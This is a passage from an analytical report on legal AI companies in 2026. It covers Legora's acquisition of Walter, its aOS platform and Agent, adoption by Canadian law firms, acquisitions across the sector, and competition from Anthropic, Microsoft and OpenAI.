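### Legora's agent and aOS

On 7 May 2026, eight weeks after the purchase, Legora announced aOS, short for "agentic operating system". It covers Legora's whole platform, from the language models to the add-ins. The name is mostly marketing, since aOS doesn't run a computer as Windows does. Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Launches aOS ‘Agentic Operating System’* (2026) noted that readers might think they already had agents and workflows, and asked what was different. Legora answered that aOS joined everything into a single system.

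Hanson divides that system into seven layers, which are easiest to follow using the founder's hosting contract as an example. The language models are at the bottom. Above them, the agentic harness picks a model and the right tools for each step and keeps track of what the agent has done. It can also split a large job among sub-agents, which work on separate parts at the same time, though a single hosting contract probably wouldn't need them.

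The data layer connects the harness to the firm's document management system and to outside sources such as legal databases. The agent would use these connections to find the missing Schedule 3. The next layer holds the firm's knowledge, including its precedents and the playbook with the 24-month minimum. Another layer contains legal tools such as research and tabular review. The lawyer's interfaces are a web application, a mobile app and add-ins for Word and Outlook. Security covers all the layers and includes a log of every file the agent opens and every tool it uses.

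On 30 April, Legora introduced a test version of a feature that ties each project to one matter in iManage (*Release Notes*, 2026). The feature respected a firm's ethical walls only if the firm built them into iManage's access control lists, which record who may open each file. It did not support walls enforced through a separate security policy, which some firms use instead.

The Legora Agent does the work within aOS. According to Legora's *Release Notes* (2026) for 3 June, a firm's administrator could switch it on in the settings. Patrick Forquer, Legora's chief revenue officer, explained how it works in an August podcast episode, *Patrick Forquer on Legora's Agentic AI, Legal Engineering, and Consumption-Based Pricing* (The Geek in Review, 2026). The lawyer gives the Agent a goal and the relevant files. The Agent reads the files, asks about anything unclear and proposes a plan. Once the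 lawyer approves the plan, the Agent may run for 20 minutes to two hours. Hanson adds that the Agent checks its output against the original goal and revises it before delivery.

Published descriptions of Walter's agent don't mention a plan for the lawyer to approve. A lawyer who approves a plan first can catch an unsuitable precedent before later edits depend on it, as long as the plan names the precedent.

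Legora advertises the Agent for much larger jobs than Walter did. In its main example, a company buying another has 100 of the target's documents to review. Sub-agents work through eight areas of law in parallel, including employment, tax and data protection, and the Agent delivers a draft report after forty minutes. Legora says the same review normally takes two senior associates and a junior several weeks. It gives no error rate and doesn't count the time lawyers would need to check the report.

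At the law firm Linklaters, 97% of weekly Legora users were using the Agent within a month of its rollout there, according to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026). Linklaters supplied that figure, which excludes lawyers who don't use Legora.

### Which parts came from Walter

Legora already had some version of most of Walter's main features before the acquisition. It had connected its software to Word and iManage in early 2025. Three months before the deal, it released two ways to use Legora from an inbox, according to Legora's *December 2025 Release Notes* (2025). One was an Outlook add-in that summarised email threads and drafted replies. The other, Email the Assistant, let a lawyer forward an email with its attachments and get an answer with citations.

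In *Introducing Legora Outlook Add-in and Email the Assistant*, Midby invited lawyers to send in "a question or task", such as reviewing a long document. Lawyers gave work to Walter's agent in a similar way. But Legora's assistant would have sent the founder's lawyer comments on the hosting contract, whereas Walter promised an edited contract and a draft reply to the client.

On 9 February 2026, about a month before the deal, Legora had also released its own editing feature, Word Edits, which changes dozens of Word files at once. Legora's *February 2026 Release Notes* (2026) promised that edits would appear as tracked changes and keep the original formatting, much as Walter had promised for its agent.

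The biggest gap was in choosing the steps of a job. When Legora launched Workflows in June 2025, it told lawyers they could enter a goal and let "the agentic system plan and complete the entire task". But Forquer later recalled that the workflow builder stopped at about five steps because the models of the time couldn't keep going. He said Legora was still "in workflow mode" that summer. Parlow and Wilson's complaint about vendors who sell chained workflows as agents therefore seems to apply to Legora's marketing nine months earlier.

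| Function | Walter's agent | Legora before the deal | Legora after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking work from email | Task assigned in Outlook; returned edited files and a draft reply | Outlook add-in and Email the Assistant (December 2025) | Outlook add-in for summaries, replies and saving files |
| Editing in Word | Tracked changes and blacklines | Word add-in (February 2025); Word Edits (February 2026) | Agent available inside Word |
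| Using iManage | Found precedents and saved new versions | Connection to iManage (February 2025) | Projects tied to iManage matters (test version, April 2026) |
| Checking against a playbook | Flagged departures | Playbooks in the Word add-in (February 2025) | Playbooks generated from precedents (April 2026) |
| Choosing its own steps | Yes, by Walter's account | Workflows of about five steps | Legora Agent (by June 2026) |

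The Legora Agent is therefore the most likely place to find Walter's influence. The two teams had already started working together when the companies announced the deal, and Legora released the Agent about twelve weeks later. Legora also bought Graceview in 2026, and Forquer said it built Graceview's technology into its platform in under 60 days, so twelve weeks was long enough for a small team to contribute.

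But Legora hasn't credited them publicly. When Legora announced aOS, it did not mention Walter, and Max Junestrand said the company had been building towards the system for three years. Walter is also absent from the product notes for 30 April and 3 June, and from Legora's *Release Notes* (2026) for 13 May. Forquer credited new language models, released around the end of 2025, with making long tasks possible. When asked in August about Legora's acquisition strategy, he named three other purchases and what each was for, such as Graceview for tracking new regulations, but did not mention Walter.

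The clearest statement that Walter's technology became part of Legora came from Fasken in July. Fasken said the acquisition had also brought in Fasken's own early work on the technology. But Fasken had advised Walter on the sale, and it made the statement while announcing that it had chosen Legora.

The similarity between the products doesn't settle the matter either, because several companies were developing the same kind of product. Legora's announcement of aOS describes a contract redline that arrives at midnight, and by morning the Agent has reviewed every change, flagged the problems and drafted a response, which is very like Walter's original pitch. But Harvey hadn't bought Walter, and its *Agentic Outlook* announced an agent for 17 June that could work across several emails and their attachments.

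Walter's most distinctive function, taking a whole job from an Outlook thread, is hard to find in what Legora has published about its product. Hanson's October profile says the Outlook add-in summarises threads, drafts replies and saves files, roughly what it did in December 2025. Legora's *Outlook Add-in for Admin* says the add-in can read only the email the user has open, a limit that Walter's listing also gave for its own add-in. Legora may offer some customers features it hasn't published, or may have put Walter's engineers on other parts of the Agent first.

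Walter's team probably contributed to the Agent, but outsiders can't separate its work from that of Legora's much larger engineering staff. That would be normal when software is rebuilt inside another company's platform, but it makes the purchase hard to judge.

Even less of Walter's older records product seems to remain. None of the products Hanson describes keeps a company's minute book or cap table. Legora's Lists product can track the tasks needed to close a deal, which is different from keeping company records. Neither company has publicly explained what happened to any client records still stored in Walter.

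### The staff and the Toronto office

Eight of Walter's nine employees were due to move to Stockholm, but Legora doesn't appear to have confirmed that all of them did. Legora named Wilson and Greg Bell as leaders of the Walter team when it announced the acquisition, but there is no public account of what either has worked on since. The most specific public statement about Wilson's work at Legora is still from March, when Parlow and Wilson wrote in a post that the two teams had already started building together.

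Lauren Cappell was to lead Legora's Canadian operations from Toronto. Decoder.ca reported on 15 April that Legora had opened an office there, its first in Canada. Legora's announcement of the office did not mention Cappell. The local spokesman in the announcement was Daniel Himmel, the Toronto-based head of legal engineering for North America, whom Legora called a founding member of its Canadian expansion. Legora's legal engineers are mostly lawyers who help customers fit the software to their work.

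She may still have been running the Canadian business. In mid-2026 Legora was recruiting two senior people in Toronto, and either could have reported to her. One would build and manage the Canadian legal engineering team. The other, the *Director, Engagement*, would get customers started, encourage them to use the product and persuade them to renew. Those duties overlap with what a chief customer officer usually does, so Legora may equally have divided the work differently from how Wilson described it in March.

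Legora's Toronto office was mainly for work with customers. Legora announced it together with an office in San Francisco and a large new engineering hub in New York. Walter's engineers were to move to Stockholm, so Canada got more of Legora's sales and support staff but lost most of the team that had built Walter's product.

Legora also grew so fast that the Walter team would be hard to spot from outside. Hanson gives Legora's headcount as 788 in October, so Walter's nine people would be just over 1% of the total, and a departure or two might easily go unreported. Kim found a high first-year departure rate among acquired workers, but Walter's rate can't be compared with it until March 2027.

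### Fasken's move to Legora

Fasken took more than six months to choose Legora. Clarke Barnes, its firm managing partner, told Wilbur that the firm had already developed and deployed several AI tools with Walter while monitoring other platforms. The firm's formal evaluation, which included a large pilot, had begun in late 2025.

Legora announced the purchase of Walter partway through Fasken's evaluation, which made Legora's plans for agents clearer to the firm. Andrea Alliston of Fasken gave weight to those clearer plans and to Legora's ability to work fully in English and French. Legora's language advantage didn't come from the deal, since Walter's add-in had supported only US English. Alliston said other platforms had caught up by September.

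Fasken announced its choice in July, and by September the rollout to nearly 1,000 corporate commercial and litigation lawyers was under way. The firm chose to start with due diligence, the review of a company's documents before a deal, and with going through transcripts of examinations for discovery, in which lawyers question the other side under oath before a trial.

Both jobs involve reading large amounts of text, and neither starts with a client's email about one contract. Fasken had helped Walter build an agent for the inbox, but prioritized different work when it adopted Legora. This suggests Walter's technology was not Fasken's main reason for choosing Legora. The acquisition probably helped more by reassuring Fasken that the people it had worked with would shape Legora's agents.

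The change also took far more effort than moving user accounts from one supplier to another. Barnes said the firm had to commit to training people, sometimes office by office. Some lawyers now spend half their time for a year on Alliston's team, building Legora workflows for their own practice areas, and a new group of "AI engagement lawyers" gives colleagues hands-on help. This work gives Fasken a good reason to stay with Legora. But Alliston said applications were changing faster than she had ever seen, and that anyone choosing one would keep wondering whether the decision was right. Neither she nor Barnes gave usage figures.

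### McCarthy Tétrault's several suppliers

McCarthy Tétrault, Walter's other known customer, uses several suppliers. Matthew Peters, a partner who leads transformation at the firm, said in a May interview that its Canadian lawyers were using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Microsoft's Copilot, Legora and Claude, among others (Wilbur, 2026, *From six-hour reviews to one*). Peters knew Walter well, and when the sale was announced, Wilson thanked him for his early support, according to Decoder.ca.

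Peters's firm starts from the workflow and picks the best tool for each part of it. It also writes some of its own software where those products fall short. Peters described a lawyer who used AI to review a term sheet in one hour instead of six, but he did not name the tool, so the time saved can't be attributed to Legora.

He is wary of depending on vendors. Some larger vendors, which he didn't name, have suggested that clients could skip law firms, and he calls these vendors "frenemies" at best. He advises firms to question vendors about their strategy, read their contracts closely and compare notes with other firms. A firm that thinks this way is unlikely to give all its work to one vendor, even if it liked Walter.

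McCarthy Tétrault uses Legora but could drop it with much less disruption than Fasken could. It isn't known how many of McCarthy Tétrault's lawyers use Legora, or whether the firm had it before the Walter deal.

### How much Walter helped Legora in Canada

In *Why McMillan partnered with legal generative AI tool Legora for firm-wide adoption*, Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 March that McMillan, a national business law firm, had adopted Legora firm-wide. The Walter deal became public on 11 March, so Lewis's claim that the purchase gave Legora immediate entry to the Canadian market doesn't fit the dates.

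After trying several products, McMillan had 100 users test Legora against a rival. Its chief executive, Bruce Chapple, said Legora told the firm that usage kept rising during the trial, which helped persuade him to skip a narrow pilot and give everyone Legora. He did not mention Walter.

Stewart McKelvey, a large firm in Atlantic Canada, had also adopted Legora firmwide by the time the Toronto office opened. Legora already had legal engineers in Canada before the purchase, according to InforCapital's summary of the deal. The new office gave Legora's existing Canadian business a permanent address. It opened only five weeks after the deal, so Legora may well have been planning it beforehand.

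Walter did bring Legora closer to two large firms, Fasken and McCarthy Tétrault. *Legal AI company Legora launches in Canada with Toronto office* (So, 2026) reported in April that both came with the acquisition as customers. For Fasken this was true only of its Walter contract, because the firm did not announce its choice of platform until months later. Legora was more careful, listing McMillan and Stewart McKelvey as its own customers and Fasken and McCarthy Tétrault as Walter's. It called the purchase "one of the foundations" of its expansion.

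After buying Walter, Legora still had to compete for other Canadian firms. On 13 April, two days before the report of Legora's Toronto office, Torys, another leading Canadian firm, announced that it had chosen Harvey for all its lawyers. Harvey, which had announced its own move into Toronto in October 2025, agreed to send staff to Torys every week to build workflows with the firm's lawyers. Torys called this a Canadian first, but Walter's engineers had worked alongside lawyers at Fasken and McCarthy Tétrault the year before, so the claim is true only if it refers to the weekly schedule. Legora was no longer the only large supplier offering this kind of help.

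## Why legal AI companies are buying each other

Legora bought four more companies within five months of buying Walter. Harvey also bought four in 2026. Clio completed a $1 billion purchase in November 2025. Business Insider described Walter's sale as part of a legal technology "rollup", in which a few companies buy many smaller ones in the same business and combine them.

### Why small companies sell and large ones buy

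Before its lawyers can use a new AI product, a law firm has to check the vendor's security, decide which client files the software may open, connect it to the document management system and train people. Fasken spent more than six months just choosing Legora. A firm can try ten products in a year, but it can't do all this for each, so after the trials it tends to keep one or two broad platforms and a few specialist tools.

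Small vendors suffer most from this. They have to pass the same security checks as Legora to sell a narrower product, often with only a handful of salespeople. Lawyers were willing to pay for Walter's agent, but six months after its launch Walter had named only two customers for it, both firms that had helped develop it.

A large vendor has already passed those checks at hundreds of firms. A startup with 20 customers that each pay $50,000 a year would bring in $1 million a year. Legora had a little over 1,000 customers in April 2026. If one in ten of them paid the same amount to add the startup's tool, Legora would bring in about $5 million a year from it. The tool would be worth more to Legora than to the startup's owners, so the two sides could agree on a price that suits both.

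Buying is also faster than building. Legora, for example, integrated Graceview in under 60 days. Many law firms are choosing a platform now and then training hundreds of lawyers on it, so a vendor that adds an important function a year late may wait a long time for another chance.

A high valuation makes purchases even cheaper for a company that pays in shares. In March, investors valued Legora at about 55 times its recurring revenue. If Legora paid $20 million in shares for the startup with $1 million of revenue, and investors valued that revenue at the same multiple, the purchase would add $55 million to Legora's value. This gain depends on the multiple staying high, and Legora's had fallen to about 44 by October. The gain is unlikely to be Legora's main reason for buying companies, since a startup of this size would add only 1% to its revenue.

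Law firms haven't settled on a single vendor. Harvey says that 80% of the Am Law 100, the highest-grossing American firms, use its product (Artificial Lawyer, *Harvey Raises $550m at $15.5bn Val, Buys Guardrails AI*, 2026). Legora says it serves more than half of the top 50 (Stanciuc, *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*, 2026). At most 20 of the 100 firms don't use Harvey, so at least six of the top 50 must use both products. The real number is probably much higher.

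### Legora's next four purchases

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Place | Team | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 11 March | Vancouver | 9 | Agent for Outlook and Word |
| Qura | 23 April | Stockholm | – | Legal research |
| Graceview | May | – | – | Monitoring of new regulations |
| Cadastral | June | – | – | AI assistant for commercial property |
| Wexler | 29 July | London | 18 | Finding and checking facts in litigation |

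Legora does not appear to have announced another purchase between the end of July and early December.

Legora bought Qura, which searches legal sources. Junestrand said that legal research would be "a cornerstone of the legal AI stack" and that Legora had evaluated startups in the field, according to ABA Journal's *Legal tech company Legora acquires AI-native legal research platform Qura*. The purchase left work to do, and in September Legora announced plans for its own citator, a tool that shows whether later courts have followed or rejected a decision. It was also hiring a team of attorney-editors, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*. It makes sense to have lawyers check a citator, since missing one overruled case can ruin a brief, but that work is slow and expensive.

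Graceview does regulatory horizon scanning, the industry's term for tracking new rules that affect a business (So, 2026, *Legora picks up Graceview with White & Case’s help*). If a country changed its data protection law, for example, a company's lawyers could find out early that their standard hosting contract needed a new clause. This is useful to corporate legal departments, which were a growing part of Legora's business.

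Cadastral sold an AI assistant that commercial property firms used to draft and review documents. Legora argued that leasing, refinancing, zoning and property disputes create a lot of legal work and that AI companies had neglected the sector, according to Global Legal Post's *Legora acquires commercial real estate AI platform Cadastral*. This purchase took Legora furthest from its original customers, because many users of such a product are not lawyers.

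Wexler is the best documented of the four. Lawyers in a large dispute may have to work through more than a million documents to establish who knew what, and when. Wexler's software breaks the documents into separate events rather than summarising them, and records who told whom what, on what date and why it matters to the case. Lawyers can trace each event to its source. Legal IT Insider's *Legora is acquiring Wexler, its fifth acquisition in 2026* (2026) lists Clifford Chance, Goodwin and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer among Wexler's users.

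Wexler seems to have sold from a position of some strength, rather than because it was a specialist that couldn't find customers. Its revenue had grown eightfold in a year, though possibly from a tiny base. Its net revenue retention was over 400%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now paying more than four times as much in total. Those customers therefore supplied at least half of its revenue.

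Wexler and Walter were both small companies with large law firms as customers, and Legora wanted their engineers as well as their software. Most of Walter's team had to move from Canada to Stockholm, where Qura was already based. Wexler's 18 people stayed in London, where they joined an engineering hub that had opened a month earlier, according to Global Legal Post's *Legora acquires UK AI litigation intelligence start-up Wexler*.

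Walter's product also overlapped more with Legora's existing product. Legora already had Word and Outlook add-ins when it bought Walter, while each later purchase added a distinct function that Legora could describe in a sentence and perhaps charge extra for. Legora said Wexler's engine would become the "fact layer" beneath its agents. It has never been as specific about Walter, perhaps because it is hard to advertise improvements to features customers thought they had already bought.

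### Clio, Spellbook and Harvey

Clio paid $1 billion for vLex, nearly twice what Legora raised in March. It was paying for a working business and a body of legal material that would take many years to assemble, while Legora bought a team of nine whose product it planned to rebuild. vLex, a Barcelona company, had an established legal research platform and its own AI tool, Vincent. ABA Journal's *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that the deal let Clio expand into a new market, large law firms, and that Clio then launched Clio Work, which combines legal work with running the firm.

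Spellbook's US$40 million for acquisitions is debt, so Spellbook has to pay it back whether or not its purchases succeed. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, it would owe $4 million a year in interest alone. That favours buying companies with paying customers. A company that raised its money by selling shares can more easily buy a team whose work may not earn anything for a year or two.

ABA Journal contrasts Legora's purchases with Harvey's preference for partnerships, such as one with Aderant that sends a draft made in Harvey to a lawyer's timekeeping software. The contrast is overdrawn. Harvey had already bought two companies by then, and it has since bought two more:

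- Hexus, a maker of AI tools, in January.
- Lume, a five-person startup, on 3 March. Its software moves data between systems that store it in different forms, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey acquires data integration startup Lume* (2026).
- Benchmark, which helps investment firms assess deals, in July.
- Guardrails AI, which makes tools for testing and controlling agents, in September.

Most of Harvey's acquisitions went into the foundations of its platform, while Legora mostly bought features that lawyers would notice. Guardrails, one of Harvey's acquisitions, has an open-source framework with more than 250,000 downloads a month, which Harvey could have used without buying the company. Harvey (2026) put more emphasis on the team's experience in working out how agents fail. The team had also built Snowglobe, which tests agents with simulated users before real people use them. Agents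 still often miss a required point in legal tasks, so the ability to find such failures may be more useful than another add-in.

Harvey remains the larger company. It raised $550 million in September at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and Legora was valued at $8.8 billion a month later. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey's recurring revenue had passed $400 million from more than 3,000 customers. (Artificial Lawyer and others give the valuation as $15.5 billion.) That is about $133,000 a year per customer, compared with $83,000 for Legora. Investors valued Harvey at about 39 times recurring revenue and Legora at up to 44 times, so they may expect Legora to grow a little faster from its smaller base.

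Legora and Harvey follow each other closely. Lewallen (2026) reported in *Legora raises $550m at $8.8bn valuation in latest funding round* that they launched products for corporate legal departments within 24 hours of each other in October. Both have also bought a company that serves an industry in which law firms have many clients. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said that buying Benchmark would help with legal work for asset managers and was not a move beyond legal work, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Buys Benchmark Asset Management Startup* (2026). Harvey already had 50 asset managers as customers. Law firms may still feel uneasy, because a client with a good enough product may send them less work.

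### Competition from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI

Legora's suppliers have become its competitors. In March, TechCrunch's *Legora reaches $5.55 billion valuation as AI legaltech boom endures* said Legora's platform ran primarily on Anthropic's Claude, while SiliconANGLE's *Legora raises $550M to fuel U.S. expansion of AI agents* (2026) said it used a mixture of models that included Claude. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude for Legal.

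Anthropic can compete without owning legal databases. Its connectors let Claude draw on documents and records in systems such as DocuSign, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*. Claude powers Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and can also use it as a tool.

Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already work in Word, where it released its Legal Agent in April. The State of Brand, a marketing site, reports that Microsoft includes the agent at no extra cost in its Copilot subscription, which costs $30 per user per month. That is $360 a year, about an eighth of the price a competitor reported for a Legora seat. Legora does much more than review contracts, so the price gap overstates Microsoft's advantage, but a firm that mainly wants contract review will still compare the two prices.

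OpenAI joined them on 17 September with Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model. It combines the model with an index of American cases, statutes and regulations, and instructions for legal analysis and writing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). OpenAI first offered it to selected law firms. Two months later it released an update and let every customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, request access (OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026)). Google had expanded its offering for lawyers in August.

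OpenAI also said that Harvey and Legora could build products on Astra for Law. Legora can therefore pay to use the model, but it will sell to some of the same firms as OpenAI.

### How the model makers could take the profit

A calculation shows why a model maker might want to sell to lawyers directly. Suppose Legora charges $3,000 a year for a seat and keeps 52% after direct costs, the average that ICONIQ projected for AI products. The direct costs are then $1,440. If all of this goes to the model maker, which spends half of it on running the model, the model maker earns $720 a year from the seat.

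If the model maker sold a similar product to the same lawyer for $2,000, it would earn $1,280. Legora could match that price, but it would have only $560 left to pay its engineers and salespeople. So the model maker could charge a third less than Legora and still earn more than it does as a supplier. It would have to pay its own salespeople and support staff, and the real costs are not public, but by this calculation it could absorb considerable extra costs and still come out ahead.

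Better models also make the software around them easier to copy. The models that made Legora's long-running Agent possible were also available to Harvey, hundreds of startups and any law firm with a few programmers. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that legal AI is of limited use on its own until it passes a hard-to-define threshold of dependability, after which it becomes immensely powerful. If a model can pass that threshold with only a few general tools, customers have less reason to pay for the software Legora adds.

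The most serious danger for Legora may be losing its direct contact with lawyers. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September launch included 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal technology vendors, of which OpenAI named only Harvey, iManage, Legora and Thomson Reuters. A lawyer can start a task in ChatGPT, which then uses Legora for part of it. This brings Legora some extra use, but if lawyers get into the habit of starting in ChatGPT, OpenAI controls which tool handles the task and could gradually replace the tools that are easiest to imitate.

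### Legora's reply

Junestrand's reply that customers want a maintained product depends on the layers Legora builds around a model. A model on its own has no information about which of a firm's hosting contracts is the approved precedent, or which clients' files a particular lawyer may not open.

Legora's purchases fit this argument. When it bought Wexler, Junestrand said that as agents did more of the work, queries about facts would "multiply by orders of magnitude". If he is right, cheaper and better models would increase demand for reliable facts, current law and well-organised precedents. A company that owned sources of all three could then profit from falling model prices.

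Legora can also switch between models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to offer. In the Vals AI run of Harvey's benchmark, the best model passed more than five times as many tasks as Claude Fable 5.2. A law firm that used only Claude would have done much worse on those tasks than one whose vendor chose the model for each job. Harvey has gone further and released its own legal model, Tenet, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Competition between models limits what any one model maker can charge Legora.

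But competitors can match some of these layers more easily than Legora suggests. A firm owns its precedents and usually stores them in a system like iManage, which also has a ChatGPT plugin, so OpenAI can reach the same documents if the firm allows it. Controls such as ethical walls take effort to get right, but a competitor with enough engineers can build them. Customers' own work, such as the workflows Fasken's lawyers are building, is probably harder to move to a competitor.

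Legora's growth gives its argument some support. The company had 1,500 customers in late July, according to Tech.eu (2026), and over 2,400 in October, with Anthropic's and Microsoft's products already on the market. But average revenue per customer was falling, and OpenAI didn't open Astra for Law to all its enterprise customers until November. It is too early to know how many firms will decide that ChatGPT is enough.

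bestpracticeai, in *Microsoft Brings the Fight Inside Word*, a newsletter, expects the largest firms to keep paying for specialist platforms and sees medium-sized firms as more exposed to Microsoft. That seems right about the medium-sized firms, which have fewer people to customise a product and more reason to use what they already pay for. The same may be true of smaller corporate legal departments, a type of customer that Legora is now adding quickly.

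The largest law firms are less dependable customers for specialist legal AI companies than the newsletter suggests. OpenAI tested and developed legal applications with Latham & Watkins, Sullivan & Cromwell and several other leading firms, and Latham is also a Harvey customer. Such a firm can afford Harvey while working with OpenAI, then drop Harvey if the cheaper arrangement proves good enough.

### What this means for work in Outlook and Word

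Of the five companies Legora bought, Walter had the specialty most exposed to this competition. Microsoft owns Outlook and Word and decides what other companies' add-ins can do in them. It could connect its Legal Agent to Outlook so that a lawyer could hand over a client's email and get back an edited contract, which is what Walter promised. Microsoft hasn't released that as a single legal product, but it faces fewer obstacles to doing so than anyone else.

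Harvey already offers much of it. Its Outlook add-in summarises threads and attachments, drafts replies and files emails with the right project. Its Word add-in can make a multi-step redline of a long agreement in a single pass, according to *Harvey Launches Microsoft 365 Copilot Integration*. General agents such as Claude Code are now good at editing Word files too. If the model makers do take the profit, soon nobody will pay extra for clean tracked changes.

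Walter's work could matter more under Junestrand's argument. The hardest parts of answering the founder's email about her hosting contract are finding the right precedent, applying the playbook and staying within the lawyer's access rights. An agent can do these the same way whether the lawyer starts in Outlook or in Legora's own application. The inbox then matters because work arrives there, and a lawyer who is used to forwarding emails to Legora's agent may not think of opening ChatGPT.

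Walter's inbox agent is therefore probably worth more to Legora for keeping lawyers on its platform than as a separate product. Even that benefit depends on Legora offering such an agent before Microsoft does, and Legora's published Outlook add-in still does much less than Walter's agent did.

### The effects on law firms

Having fewer suppliers would mean fewer security reviews, contracts and training sessions, and could also make the software work better. Richard Bruner, a lawyer at the Florida firm Trenam, told ABA Journal that he wanted one place where a team could see the current state of a deal without "reexplaining the matter every time". If the contract and research tools share a record of the matter, the lawyer only has to note once that the founder's supplier will hold customer data.

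Using fewer systems may save lawyers a fair amount of time. Harvey cites a survey in which nearly 70% of in-house lawyers said they spent over an hour a day switching between systems. Harvey was promoting an integration at the time, and people are not very good at estimating how long they spend on such tasks, but the complaint is believable.

This convenience also has drawbacks for firms. When a vendor is sold, its customers may lose a product they had chosen and trained people to use. Anyone still using Walter's old records product had no obvious replacement at Legora. Wexler's founders say they will continue to serve their clients. But a firm that uses Harvey for most of its work and Wexler for disputes now depends on Legora, Harvey's main competitor, and may have to buy more of Legora's platform to keep using Wexler.

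Customers of a small vendor that stays independent are also at risk, because it may run out of money. A sale to Legora is usually better for them than a shutdown, because someone will at least help them move to another product.

Relying on a single supplier also means that one failure can do more damage. Sverre Roang, who leads practice innovation at the law firm Husch Blackwell, warned in ABA Journal of a "consolidation of risk". If one company handles a firm's research, contracts and litigation files, a security breach could expose all three, and an outage could stop work across the firm. The supplier also gains power over prices, because a firm with a thousand lawyers who have built their habits and workflows around a platform can hardly threaten to leave over a 20% increase.

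Adam Curphey, director of innovation at the law firm Macfarlanes, expects firms to run several specialised agents instead of picking one tool, according to The State of Brand. McCarthy Tétrault already works this way. This requires more reviews and training, but the firm can compare suppliers on real work and move work between them.

A firm that prefers a single platform can still protect itself in the contract. It can ask for the right to leave if the vendor is sold, long notice before the vendor discontinues a product, and copies of the firm's playbooks and workflows in a form that other software can read. The copies are the hardest to get. A playbook is mostly text and easy to move, but a workflow written for Legora's tools would need rebuilding elsewhere, so a careful firm would also keep a plain written description of each workflow.
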